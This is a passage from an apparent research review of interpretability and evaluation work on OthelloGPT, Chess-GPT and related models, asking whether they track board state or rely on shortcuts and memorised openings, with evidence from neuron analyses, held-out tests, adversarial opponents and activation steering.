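One rule concerns the line A4, B4, C4, D4, which runs from the edge to the centre. If a player has just put a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, neuron 421 in layer 1 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule makes sense because a disc on A4 often captures discs along this line, which then belong to the player who has just moved. It needs no condition for D4, which is occupied from the start. The rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

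*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the accompanying case study, traces this neuron's inputs. One neuron in layer 0 detects the disc on A4 and excites the traced neuron. Another neuron in layer 0 blocks the traced neuron if B4 is empty, using information from three attention heads about whether B4 has already been played.

The rule can fail because a disc on A4 may capture in another direction and leave B4 or C4 unchanged. In 13 of the 50 games in the case study, at least one of those two squares did not end up as "theirs". In six of them, the square was empty and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, the square was "mine" but the neuron still responded, which made the board representation less accurate until other parts of the network corrected it by layer 4. In the example that the study followed most closely, the rule accounted for only 20–25% of the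 change in how the model represented C4 between layers 0 and 1.

The rules that turn a board into legal moves are easier to list, because each describes one line of discs that a move can capture. There are 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each square. jylin04 and colleagues treated each neuron as a detector and compared its activity with the patterns on 60,000 boards. They scored each neuron with F1, which is high only if the neuron responds to nearly all the boards with its patterns and to few others. They found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99. At that threshold, the neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each corresponded to a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the threshold was lowered to 0.9 and all neurons were included.

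Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves, so each neuron has a small effect that is mostly specific to its move. Illegal moves next to existing discs also scored higher than other illegal moves. The researchers suspect a simpler rule behind this, since every legal move is next to a disc, though not every such square is legal.

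The researchers' best guess is that the model learned a "bag of independent heuristics", but they call their work an interim report and say the model may also have learned a single compact algorithm. Their evidence is stronger for the pattern detectors, which they counted across the whole board, than for how the model works out the piece colours, for which they traced only one rule in detail.

### How much do the rules explain?

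Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 holds an opponent's disc. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the trees' outputs replaced these well-explained neurons, but its predictions became much worse when the neurons were removed.

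Singh and colleagues also removed the neurons for a particular pattern and looked at positions where that pattern made a move legal. On the 48 squares outside the central block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of these positions, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons evidently do what the trees describe, but the model usually still predicts the move without them. They conclude that the model must have other mechanisms they have not found.

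Their trees start from the true board, so they explain how the model gets from a board to its legal moves, but not how it gets from a list of moves to a board. Whether the model uses a shortcut depends mainly on that earlier step. For example, a neuron that checks whether E2 is "theirs" will give the wrong answer if the earlier computation gets the colour of E2 wrong.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) examines how the model's attention layers compute the colour of each disc. Most attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves and give less weight to older plies. Maar hypothesises that the heads copy each disc's colour from previous plies, with extra weight on plies where the disc changed colour. Over 64,000 games, this simplified account, which Maar calls a rough approximation, matched the attention layers' output on disc colour 81.8% of the time, and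 up to 97% for some squares and stages of the game.

Maar then tested whether individual neurons flip discs according to simple rules, each defined by a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the end of the line. If they do, the model should still flip the right discs when only the neurons matching the relevant rule are left on. This worked no better than switching off every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons matched the rule and so stayed on. Maar considers this mild evidence against single neurons following readable rules, but tested only one family of rules and did not rule out a bug in the code. The model may spread a rule over many neurons, in which case neither Maar's test nor a list of single neurons would capture it.

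### Where does a shortcut end?

The A4 rule alone is a shortcut, because it gives the wrong colours whenever the capture goes another way. But whether the network tracks the state depends on everything it computes. If other rules correct every mistake the A4 rule makes, the rules together track the state, even if they are untidy. A compact general procedure that mishandles en passant doesn't track the state.

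A commenter on jylin04 and colleagues' post compares the model to an electronic circuit that adds two numbers in a few parallel steps. Each part of the circuit does a trivial logical operation that doesn't look like addition. A program that checks legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. The commenter proposes asking whether a short description could generate the whole collection of rules. The description "for each square and direction, look for a line of enemy discs with one of your own at the end" covers all 1,036 Othello patterns, so a network with a reliable detector for every pattern would have the general rule written out case by case. The colour rules found so far have no such description.

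Another comment gives a reason to expect approximate rules in a transformer. A program needs the finished board from the previous ply to work out which discs a move flips. If a transformer finishes each board in layer 5, that layer can't use the previous finished board to compute the current one, because attention reads only what earlier positions held before that layer. The network has to work with partly computed boards, which may be only probably right. Maar's measurements fit this explanation, since each layer's representation of the board is very accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse.

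Some researchers conclude from the Othello results that the model has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the board that its predictions depend on. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes many early circuits that together compute a single representation of the board and many later circuits that use it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of the rules and the board state. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiments to seven language models and concludes that they all learn the layout of the board. This finding only partly supports the world-model view, because a model could learn which squares are neighbours and still fail to track the colours of the discs on them.

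On the other reading, the board inside the model is just the sum of many local guesses, which is not state tracking by the strict definition. jylin04 and colleagues point out that the model, despite having millions of parameters, still makes errors that a simple Othello program would not. An error rate of 0.01% per prediction would mean an illegal top prediction in roughly one game in 170, if the errors are spread evenly.

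The two readings are consistent on most of the facts, since a sum of local guesses can still be a single board that later layers use, but they have different implications for unusual games. If the model depends on guesses that are usually right, its errors should be concentrated in positions where several guesses fail together. jylin04 and colleagues therefore suggest examining the errors, but ordinary test games produce very few. Maar measured an error rate of 0.007% on 1,024 games, or about four illegal predictions.

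A model can also predict legal moves while representing the board incorrectly. In the two games with captures on d5, White has the same legal moves whether the black piece is a queen or a knight. A model that mistook one for the other would pass a legality test on that ply and might fail only on the next one. A test of the exact state, like the benchmark by Walker and Lyons, would detect the error immediately.

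Training probably corrects a local guess more when the guess fails more often in the training games. The A4 rule failed in seven of the case study's 50 random games, so correcting it often improves the model's predictions. A model trained on human games may learn the rule that e2 is empty after e7e5 g1f3 b8c6. Games that break this rule are much rarer, so correcting it improves far fewer predictions.

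## What do tests on unseen games rule out?

The simplest check for exact recall is to test a model on games it has never seen. Toshniwal and colleagues did this with chess models trained on human games, and Li and colleagues did it with an Othello model trained on random games.

The chess games came from Millionbase, a free collection of good-quality games. Toshniwal and colleagues removed duplicates and very short or very long games, which left about 2.5 million. They drew 200,000 of these for training, took smaller training sets of 15,000 and 50,000 from the same pool, and set aside another 50,000 games for test prompts. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on each training set.

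In the test outlined earlier, the model is given a new prefix of 51 to 100 plies and a square, and must predict where the piece on that square goes. The test includes 1,000 prompts for the piece that the player moved next and 1,000 for another movable piece. It excludes pawns because they have so few moves.

| Training games | Legal destination, piece the player moved | Legal destination, another piece | Player's exact destination |
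|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 26.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 52.0% |

### Too deep for recall

Few chess games still match an earlier one after ply 20, so almost any 51-ply prefix would have been new even without a check for duplicates. Exact recall can't explain the results in the table. But testing at this depth skips the opening, so a model could have memorised the first 20 plies of every popular line without affecting its score.

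The improvement with more data is also evidence against recall. By Blasius and Tönjes's formula, increasing the training set from 15,000 to 200,000 games moves the boundary between popular and rare lines only from about ply 11 to ply 13. Two or three more plies of familiar opening can't raise the legal-move rate forty plies later from 74.0% to 97.7%, so the extra games must have taught the model something that carries over to new ones. The larger training set also meant more training steps, which could account for some of the gain. In *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, Stöckl (2021) found that more games gave significantly better results for the same training time, so the variety of the games seems to matter too.

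Some of what carried over to unseen games was knowledge of the pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues trained another model on the 15,000 games, adding the piece's letter to a quarter of the moves. The legal-move rate rose from 74.0% to 88.4%, even though the test prompts had no letters. With 200,000 games, adding letters made almost no difference, presumably because the model trained without them had already learned to identify the pieces from the moves.

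The researchers also measured how well the models predicted every ply of 15,000 unseen games, openings included. They used perplexity, the number of equally likely moves that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. Perplexity fell from 23.6 with the smallest training set to 7.7 with the largest.

A rough calculation suggests that recall and knowledge of the rules can't account for the model's perplexity of 7.7. Suppose a predictor recalled a fifth of all plies with certainty, which is more than the 16% that a lookup table could get right in Walker and Lyons's much larger collection. On the other plies, suppose it knew the rules perfectly and guessed evenly among about 32 legal moves, an uncertainty of 5 bits. Its average would be 4 bits, or a perplexity of 16. Many positions have fewer legal moves, so the true figure would be somewhat lower, but still far above 7.7. The model had evidently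 learned which moves people prefer in positions it had never seen, but a shortcut based on move-sequence statistics would use the same knowledge.

### Pieces that the player left alone

A model that knew the rules and the board, and always chose a legal destination, would do equally well on both versions of the test. The models did worse on pieces that the player had not moved. With more data, the gap shrank from 8.5 to 5.8 percentage points, but the ratio between the error rates grew. Illegal predictions were 1.3 times as common for the other pieces as for the moved ones with 15,000 games, twice as common with 50,000, and 3.5 times as common with 200,000. More human games thus reduced errors proportionally more for the pieces that players had moved, as one would expect if the models relied partly on human move statistics.

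For example, after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White's king on e1 can legally move to d2 or e2, though hardly anyone would play either. Early in a game, a move that starts on e1 is usually castling, e1g1, which is illegal here because the bishop is still on f1. A model that relied on which square usually follows e1 would predict g1.

Toshniwal and colleagues explain the gap in a similar way. Their models were trained only on actual games, in which players choose "meaningful" moves, and the other pieces had legal moves but no meaningful ones. Balogh and Jelasity noted that good games lack bad moves as well as illegal ones, so under this explanation a network could represent the whole position correctly and still choose an illegal square when every legal one is bad.

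There is some evidence that the lack of sensible moves isn't the only cause of the gap. Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a model that received the piece's letter before every move, in both training and testing. With 200,000 games, its legal-move rate was 98.2% for the moved pieces and 95.2% for the others, a gap about half as large as before. Letters don't make bad moves sensible, so if the lack of sensible moves were the only cause, the gap should have stayed roughly the same.

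*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) breaks the errors down by type. For the other pieces, the plain model mistook the type of piece only four times, so the letters can't have helped much by naming the piece in the prompt. With the letters, moves through an obstructing piece fell from 26 to 13, and moves that left the king in check fell from 49 to 31. Both kinds of error depend on pieces elsewhere on the board, so the plain model seems to have tracked the position incompletely, although the comparison is between two separately trained networks.

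Toshniwal offers the mix of pieces as another reason for the gap. Kings made up about 33% of the prompts for other pieces but only 13% of those for moved pieces, and king moves are more likely to end in check. For the moved pieces, the plain model left the king in check 12 times. Even if all 12 errors came from king moves, 2.5 times as many king prompts would raise the count only to about 30, and the count for other pieces was 49. With numbers this small, some of the difference could be chance, but the mix of pieces probably explains only part of it.

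R-precision is a stricter score. For a piece with five legal destinations, it is the share of the model's five highest-ranked squares that are legal. With 200,000 games, the plain model scored 85.6% for moved pieces and 83.8% for the others. This score almost removes the gap between the two groups, so the advantage on moved pieces lies mostly in the model's first choice, where knowing what people play helps most. The comparison isn't exact, because pieces with few legal squares may be more common in one group than in the other. Even for moved pieces, about one in seven of these top-ranked squares was illegal, which the 97.7% figure doesn't show.

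### A window of 25 plies

If the models relied only on the last few plies, hiding earlier plies should not make them less accurate. Toshniwal and colleagues restricted attention to the 50 most recent tokens, which is 25 plies. With 50,000 training games, the legal-move rate fell from 92.9% to 86.0% for moved pieces and from 85.8% to 80.9% for other pieces. With 15,000 games, both rates fell by about 5 points. Statistics about the last few plies therefore don't fully explain the unrestricted models' performance.

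The restricted model could still receive information about older moves indirectly. In each layer, a token can access information from up to 50 tokens back, and those tokens received information from still earlier ones in the previous layer. Over twelve layers, information about the first moves of the game can reach the prediction. So the 86.0% does not measure how well a model can do with only 25 plies. The drop also does not prove that the full model used older moves to work out the board, because those moves would also help a model that only records which moves have occurred.

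The result for 200,000 games is probably a misprint. In the published table, the restricted model scores 95.8% for moved pieces and 90.5% for the others, and all five of its scores are identical to those of Performer, a transformer variant that approximates attention to save computation. The duplicate scores appear in both the 2022 conference version of the paper and the thesis.

Toshniwal's thesis also reports that Performer made 42 illegal predictions out of 1,000 for moved pieces and 95 out of 1,000 for the others, which gives scores of exactly 95.8% and 90.5%. These scores therefore belong to Performer, and the row for the restricted model looks like a copying error. It remains unknown how much the restriction harmed the best model.

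### An Othello opening held back

Li and colleagues first tested Othello-GPT on unseen random games and got the 0.01% error rate mentioned earlier. Recall can't explain this result over most of the game, but it could have helped in the first eight plies or so, where random games still overlap.

To test whether their Othello model was memorising sequences, Li and colleagues retrained it on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excludes a quarter of all possible games. The new model's error rate was 0.02%. They write that none of the test sequences were in its training data, which implies that the test games all began with C5, although they don't say so.

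The model handled openings it could not have memorised, and this conclusion hardly depends on the makeup of the test set. If the test set instead contained all four first moves equally, and the error rate on the three familiar ones stayed at 0.01%, the rate on C5 games would have been about 0.05%. Even if all those errors fell in the first ten of 60 plies, the error rate over those plies would have been only about 0.3%.

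Removing the quarter of games that open with C5 has a limited effect, because C5 remains a common move later in the other games. The training data still includes discs on that square and captures along every line through it. Some positions from the removed games also remain because other move orders lead to them, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, C5 C6 D6 is missing from the skewed training set, but D6 C6 C5 is allowed and leads to the same position with White to move. A model that only records which player has placed a disc on which square, in any order, would treat the two sequences alike and could pass this part of the test without working out the discs' current colours.

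Li and colleagues answer that they wanted to prevent memorisation of the input, and that the network receives only moves, not boards. This is a fair defence of their claim that "pure sequence memorization" cannot explain the result, but it doesn't rule out an explanation based on looser regularities.

The test also provides little evidence about human openings. Storing long openings does little to help a model predict random games, but it helps at nearly every early ply of human games. Li and colleagues also trained a model on human championship games, but they randomly split those games into training and test sets, so both would contain the same popular openings.

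### What a new prefix leaves open

Suppose a predictor uses a prefix x only through some summary φ(x). If it relies on exact recall, φ(x) is the whole prefix x. If it relies on a statistic about the last three plies, φ(x) is those three plies. If it relies on an unordered record, φ(x) is the set of moves played, and if it tracks state, φ(x) is the board state.

A predictor that summarises a prefix x as φ(x) can use what it learned from a training prefix x′ whenever φ(x) = φ(x′). Exact recall requires x′ to be identical to x, so it has no match when x is new, but any coarser summary may still have one. Good results on new prefixes therefore rule out exact recall as the explanation for those predictions, while move-sequence statistics and state tracking both remain possible. The same model may still use recall on prefixes that appeared in training.

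Prefixes like the e2e4 and g2g3 pair discussed earlier can help distinguish reliance on move statistics from state tracking. Ordinary held-out games contain few such prefixes, because people mostly make the usual moves in the usual circumstances.

Toshniwal and colleagues compare their transformers with other neural networks and, for predicting the player's exact move, with random legal choices. Li and colleagues compare Othello-GPT with an untrained copy, which chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time. Neither comparison shows how often one could predict a legal move on the same prompts just by counting which moves tend to follow which. It would help to know this, because 97.7% would be much stronger evidence of state tracking if counting scored 60% than if it scored 95%.

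Walker and Lyons give a reason to think unseen human games are too easy a test. Their networks output the board itself. Scores on held-out human games had largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, but on random games cut to the same lengths, the designs still differed clearly up to the largest size, about 43 million. So networks that look equally good on new human games can differ in how well they track the board.

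The most direct test for recall of openings would repeat Li and colleagues' experiment with human games, removing a whole opening from training and then testing the model on it. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a model trained on human games, in either chess or Othello. Walker and Lyons come close in scale and care, but they assign whole games to training or validation by a code computed from each game's identifier, regardless of the opening.

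In chess, such a test might remove games with the Sicilian Defence, which begins e2e4 c7c5, from the training data. It would also have to remove games that reach the same positions by other move orders, since g1f3 c7c5 e2e4 leads to the same board as e2e4 c7c5 g1f3. A control model would train on the same number of games with the Sicilian left in. The test would then compare the two models' legal-move rates in Sicilian games. Their accuracy at predicting the player's move would be less informative, because a model trained without the Sicilian could track the board perfectly and still not predict which moves players prefer there.

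A large drop in the legal-move rate would show that the model depends on having seen the opening, or at least the pawn structures and piece placements that usually come with it. If there were no drop, the model would not need to recall that opening to play legally, but it could still be using statistics learned from other openings.

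## What happens when a game is forced off the usual lines?

In human games the model wasn't trained on, positions where move-sequence statistics would suggest an illegal move are rare. A harder test is to have the model play an opponent that makes legal moves but doesn't have to play like a person.

Balogh and Jelasity tested 24 chess models in this way, half of them trained on random games. The model most relevant to human openings is a transformer with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, trained only to predict the next token in 16 million Lichess games written in UCI notation. On 10,000 unseen games, 99.85% of its moves were legal.

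Each test game begins with a set opening. The opponent then plays White, using only legal moves, and the model plays Black, always choosing its top prediction. The opponent succeeds if the model replies with an illegal move or predicts that the game has ended when it hasn't. Balogh and Jelasity ran 1,000 games for each combination of opponent and opening. The success rates are shares of games, so one illegal reply is enough to make even a long game a success for the opponent.

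### Five opponents

The simplest opponent plays random legal moves. Another plays the legal move that the model rates most likely for White, so the model in effect plays both sides, but White can't make illegal moves. A third plays the legal move that the model rates least likely. A fourth uses a board probe and plays the move that leads to the largest error in the probe's reading of the board.

The strongest opponent looks one ply ahead. For each legal move a that it could play after the prefix x, it finds the illegal reply b to which the model gives the highest probability. It then plays the move for which that probability is greatest:

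a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of p(b | x, a) ].

Suppose the opponent is playing White and choosing between f1b5 and a2a4 in a common opening. If the model's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 0.1% after f1b5 and 3% after a2a4, the opponent plays a2a4. The model will probably still reply legally, but the opponent repeats the search every turn until the model's most probable reply is illegal or the game ends. This method requires access to the model's probabilities and takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as the opponents that run the model once per turn.

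### Familiar openings and random ones

The familiar openings are the first 10 moves of games in the training data. This probably means 10 plies, because the paper generally counts each player's move separately. The random openings are 20, 40 or 60 plies of random legal moves, none of which occur in the training data. The table shows how often each opponent succeeded against the Lichess model. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the increases that Balogh and Jelasity report.

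| How the opponent chooses its move | Familiar opening | 20 random plies | 40 random plies | 60 random plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Most likely move, according to the model | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Least likely move, according to the model | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Largest error in the probe's board | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
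| Most probable illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

Exact recall has little to do with these differences. Lichess games stop matching any game in the training data after about 11 plies on average, and games against an opponent that plays random moves will usually do so sooner. The model therefore had to reply to move sequences it had not seen in training almost throughout, whichever opening came first. But the familiar openings gave it ordinary positions, with most pieces on squares where they often stand.

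The model's results against the random opponent look worse counted per game than per move. After a familiar opening, these games lasted about 50 more plies on average, of which the model played 25. It made an illegal move in 10.7% of them, which is roughly one in 235 moves, or 0.4%, compared with 0.15% in ordinary games. If games after random openings last equally long, about 1% of the model's moves were illegal after 20 random plies and about 2% after 60, when the positions were very strange.

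That is hard to explain if the model only follows common sequences. So is its record against an opponent that breaks the usual patterns by always playing the least expected move. After familiar openings, the model got through about 93% of those games without a failure. It must still have a good deal of information about the position in games that look nothing like its training data, though not enough to be right every time.

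The strongest opponent's 39% success rate is compatible with a legal-move rate of 99.85% because the opponent tries so many moves. With 30 legal moves per turn, it examines 750 continuations in 25 turns. At an error rate of 0.15%, the model would reply illegally to about one of them. The search can therefore succeed often by finding errors that are rare in normal play. It proves that the model is unsound, which was its purpose, but the random opponent gives a better idea of how often the model fails in unfamiliar positions.

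A variant of the opponent that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, instead of looking only at the largest, exceeded 39%, succeeding in 48.1% of games after familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity also trained a model with the newer LLaMA design on the same games. After familiar openings, the random opponent beat this model in 22.9% of games and the strongest opponent beat it in 65.9%.

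The amount of training data matters too. After familiar openings, the random opponent succeeded 82.3% of the time against a model trained on 500,000 human games from Millionbase. The much lower rate against the Lichess model suggests that most of what a model learns from a large collection of human games is useful beyond the usual lines, although the two collections also differ in standard of play.

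### Does the model steer back to familiar games?

Balogh and Jelasity think the Lichess model looks sound after ordinary openings because it tends to keep the game close to its training data, where its predictions are reliable. Training on human games teaches it to predict good moves as well as legal ones, so it concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves, and playing those leads to familiar positions. A long random opening takes the game too far from the training data for this to work. They conclude that the model has not learned the general rules by which one position leads to the next.

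Another of their experiments fits this account. When the model picked at random from its four most likely tokens instead of always taking the first, the strongest opponent's success rate after familiar openings rose from about 39% to 65.4%. This is close to the rate after 20 random plies, so the model's first choices do seem to steer the game away from positions where it makes illegal moves. However, lower-ranked tokens are also more likely to be illegal in any position, which would raise the success rate even if the first choices had no steering effect.

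When the model also chose White's moves, its failure rate after 60 random plies was only 6 points higher than after familiar openings, compared with 39 points higher against the random opponent. This may be because the game returns to normal positions when both sides play normally, whereas a random opponent keeps disrupting it. But most failures in the self-played games were false predictions that the game was over, which complicates the comparison.

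A direct test would measure whether the positions become more ordinary as the game goes on, for example by comparing their pawn structures with those in the training games. Without such a test, a simpler possibility is that the model tracks the board approximately, with a method that works less well in unusual positions. It would then fail more often after random openings even if its own moves did not bring the game back to familiar positions.

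### Failures that are not illegal moves

About 70% of the Lichess training games stop before the rules end them, because a player resigns, the players agree to a draw or someone runs out of time. According to Balogh and Jelasity, this usually happens just after a serious mistake. A model that imitates these games should sometimes predict the end of the game in a lost position. That prediction is an error under the rules, but it doesn't show that the model is tracking the pieces incorrectly.

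When the model also chose White's moves after familiar openings, 21.2% of games failed with a false ending and only 3.0% with an illegal move. Against the random opponent, 2.4% failed with a false ending and 4.9% with an illegal move. Together these make 7.3%, less than the 10.7% in the main results. The missing cases may be games that ran past 150 plies, the maximum in the training data, where the models fail very often. The published breakdown covers only familiar openings, so it is unclear how many failures after random openings were illegal moves.

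Balogh and Jelasity also classified the errors. If a model tries to move from an empty square or to move an opponent's piece, its representation of the board is clearly wrong. Two other kinds of error were among the most common in every model. In one, the chosen piece had no legal move, perhaps because other pieces blocked it or because the king was in check and the piece couldn't help. The other was a mixed group that included jumping over pieces and castling illegally. Both kinds could come from a wrong representation of the board or from misapplying the rules to a correct one. Toshniwal and colleagues' models likewise struggled most with rules that involve several pieces.

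Among models trained on large collections of human or engine games, those that learned by next-token prediction, like the Lichess model, made most of their rule errors with pawns. A pawn moves forward only onto an empty square and diagonally only to capture, so a model's small mistakes about the board may be especially likely to cause illegal pawn moves. A common pawn move also looks the same in the game record whether or not a piece has just blocked the pawn's path.

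### Length or unfamiliarity?

The random openings are both stranger and longer than the familiar ones. The longest games in the training data last 150 plies, which leaves 140 plies after a familiar opening of 10 but only 90 after a random opening of 60. Some of the increase from 10.7% to 49.5% could therefore come from games that ran past 150 plies, as could some of the strongest opponent's 86.4%.

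The comparison with 20 random plies is least affected by this problem, because those openings are only about 10 plies longer than the familiar ones. The random opponent's success rate still more than doubled, to 24.4%, and the strongest opponent's rose by 28 points. Starting the same attacks after 20, 40 and 60 plies of ordinary human play would separate the two effects more clearly.

Walker and Lyons did control for length, but in a different kind of experiment. They trained four network designs, one transformer and three recurrent, to output the full state after every ply instead of the next move. The training data was about 10 million human games, with no random ones. A prediction counts as exact only if every part of the state is right, including the two move counters.

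Walker and Lyons tested each network on three sets of 10,000 games. The human games average 69 plies. The random games average 328, because they usually continue until the rules end them and neither side is trying to win. For the third set, they paired each human game with a random game at least as long, and cut the random game to the same length. The table shows the share of positions that the largest networks got exactly right. The last column ignores the move counters.

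| Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Full random games | Full random games, without counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.10% |
| SLiCE (recurrent) | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.64% |
| Mamba-3 (recurrent) | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.01% |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.43% |

The first two columns compare human games with random games shortened to equal length, to show the effect of unfamiliar play. Each set contains 699,713 positions, including starting positions. The transformer made an error in about 280 positions in the human games and about 18,000 in the random ones. It tracked 99.6% of the human games correctly from start to finish, but only 76.6% of the random games.

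When Walker and Lyons removed every human prefix that also occurred in training, the transformer was still exact on 99.95% of the remaining positions, so known lines don't explain its high score on human games. Its lower score on random games isn't due to new moves, since every move in the random test set, such as e2e4, also occurs somewhere in the training data. The random games combine these moves in unfamiliar orders and produce unfamiliar positions. The transformer had evidently learned a way of tracking the board that depends partly on what human games look like.

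Extra length has a much larger effect. On the full random games, the transformer was exact on 99.99% of positions in the first 20 plies, 89.75% between plies 80 and 100, and 37.61% between plies 320 and 340. By ply 400 it was almost never exact. Very few human games last nearly that long, so the network had little or no training at such lengths.

Some of these errors are in the move numbers rather than the pieces, because in a very long game the networks must output numbers they have rarely or never seen. Gated DeltaNet has the lowest score on the full random games, but ignoring these counters raises it from 61.19% to 87.43%, ahead of the transformer and SLiCE. The counters account for less of the transformer's errors, since it still scores only 81.10% without them.

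Length and unfamiliarity cannot be fully separated, because a random game becomes less familiar as it continues. After a few random plies, most pieces are still on their starting squares, but by ply 90 the position may resemble nothing in a human game. The shortened set is also slightly selective, because a random game must be long enough to be paired with a long human game. Some errors in that set may also come from the counters, but Walker and Lyons break down the errors only for full games. The true gap in tracking the board may therefore be smaller than the 2.6 points in the table.

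Larger networks handled unfamiliar play better, even though they trained only on human games. A transformer with 18 million parameters was exactly right on 99.86% of positions in human games and 92.51% in the shortened random games. A transformer twice that size cut the error rate on the random games from 7.5% to 2.6%. Human games seem to contain enough information for a transformer to learn a fairly general method. However, these networks trained on the correct state, which is a much more direct signal than the next move.

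### Is the model imitating weak players?

A model trained to predict human moves might play badly after a strange opening even if it still tracks the board correctly. If the first 20 plies look random, the players are probably beginners, so the best prediction for the next move is one a beginner would make, which is often a bad move.

Karvonen tested this by playing Chess-GPT against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, rated at roughly 1300 Elo. Over 5,000 games from the normal starting position, the 16-layer version scored 69.6%, counting a draw as half a win. When the games began with 20 random plies, its score fell to 16.7%. The 8-layer version's score fell from 49.6% to 15.7%.

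Chess-GPT's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7% after random openings. A reader of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* suggested that such openings might make all games more even, but that would only have pulled the score towards 50%. Karvonen also checked by having two levels of Stockfish play each other. The stronger level scored 81.2% both from the normal start and after 20 random plies, and 77.9% after 40. Another pair of levels gave less regular results, with the stronger side doing better after 20 random plies, but neither pair showed a drop close to Chess-GPT's.

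The follow-up post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* presents the weak-player explanation and two pieces of evidence for it. The first comes from a probe that predicts White's strength from Chess-GPT's activations. In ordinary games, the probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. In 4,000 games with random openings, it classified White as weak 99.4% of the time.

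The probe had only two possible answers and was trained on ordinary games, so its output on random games might not reflect any estimate of strength that the model uses. The second piece of evidence addresses this problem by changing the model's activations and measuring the effect on play.

Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, v, is a direction in the activations that separates strong play from weak play. During a game, the intervention replaces the activations h in several layers with

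h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the size of the change. A positive α should make the model predict the moves of a stronger player, and a negative α those of a weaker one.

After random openings, adding the direction raised the 16-layer model's score from 16.7% to 43.2% and the 8-layer model's from 15.7% to 31.3%. Much of the lost strength was evidently still available in the models. In games from the normal start, adding it raised the scores by only 2.7 and 5.2 points respectively. This makes it less likely that the change simply improves play everywhere, although the scores also had less room to rise. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect, and the 16-layer model's score in games from the normal start fell to 11.9%.

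The intervention restored about half of what the 16-layer model had lost. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* leaves open whether a better intervention would recover the rest or whether the model is actually worse at playing unfamiliar games. Both could be true. The vector v may also do more than change an estimate of strength, for instance by moving the activations closer to those of normal games. But the weak-player explanation predicted the result and remains the most natural account of much of the drop in playing strength.

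### Bad moves are not illegal moves

This explanation is much less helpful for illegal moves, because the training games don't contain any. A beginner on Lichess may give away a queen but can't play an illegal move. A model that tracks the board and predicts the moves a beginner would play should therefore output bad but legal moves.

To make the argument exact, let s be the strength of the player and S the board state after the prefix x. A model that combined the two correctly would give a move m the probability

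p(m | x) = Σ p(s | x) p(m | S, s),

where the sum runs over all possible strengths. If m is illegal in S, then p(m | S, s) is zero for every s, because no player of any strength can make the move. Changing the estimate of strength changes how much weight each term gets, but the sum remains zero.

Real networks never give a move a probability of exactly zero, so a low estimate of the player's strength can still contribute to an illegal move. Suppose a model gives 5% to an illegal move in some position. If it estimates that the player is strong and gives 50% to the best legal move, its top prediction is legal. If it estimates that the player is a beginner, it may spread its probability over so many legal moves that none gets more than 4%, which makes the illegal move its top prediction. The low estimate exposes an error that was already there, because a model that tracked the board reliably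 would have given the illegal move almost no probability in either case.

Imitation can also explain false endings, since people resign in bad positions. Some of the failures after random openings may be false endings, especially if the random moves left Black in a lost position. In that case, there would be fewer real illegal moves behind the 49.5%, but imitation can't explain the ones that remain.

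To test how much the estimate of strength matters for legality, one could combine the two experiments by giving Chess-GPT random openings and counting its illegal moves with and without raising the estimate. If the illegal moves came mainly from spreading probability too thinly, raising the estimate should make them rarer. Karvonen reports scores for these games and says that the legal-move rate stayed above 98% after the skill interventions. The 16-layer model's normal rate is 99.8%, so the reported figure is consistent with anything from fewer illegal moves to nearly ten times as many.

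Walker and Lyons's networks avoid the problem because they predict the board position rather than the player's next move. A given sequence of moves leads to only one correct position, whether a beginner or a grandmaster played it. Their transformer still made about 65 times as many errors in random games as in human games of the same length, and imitation of weak players can't explain any of those errors.

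## Does a model that is given the board still depend on familiar positions?

A model that reads only moves may play badly after a random opening because it has lost track of the pieces or because the position is unfamiliar. Models that are given the position are a useful control because they don't have to reconstruct the board from the moves. If they also play worse in unfamiliar positions, losing track of the pieces can't be the reason.

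Researchers usually supply the position in FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), a line of text that lists the board row by row and then gives the side to move, the castling rights and any en passant square. In the Spanish opening, Black's back row is r1bqkbnr, where lower-case letters stand for black pieces and the 1 is the empty square the knight left. The knight is now in the row 2n5, which means two empty squares, a knight and five empty squares.

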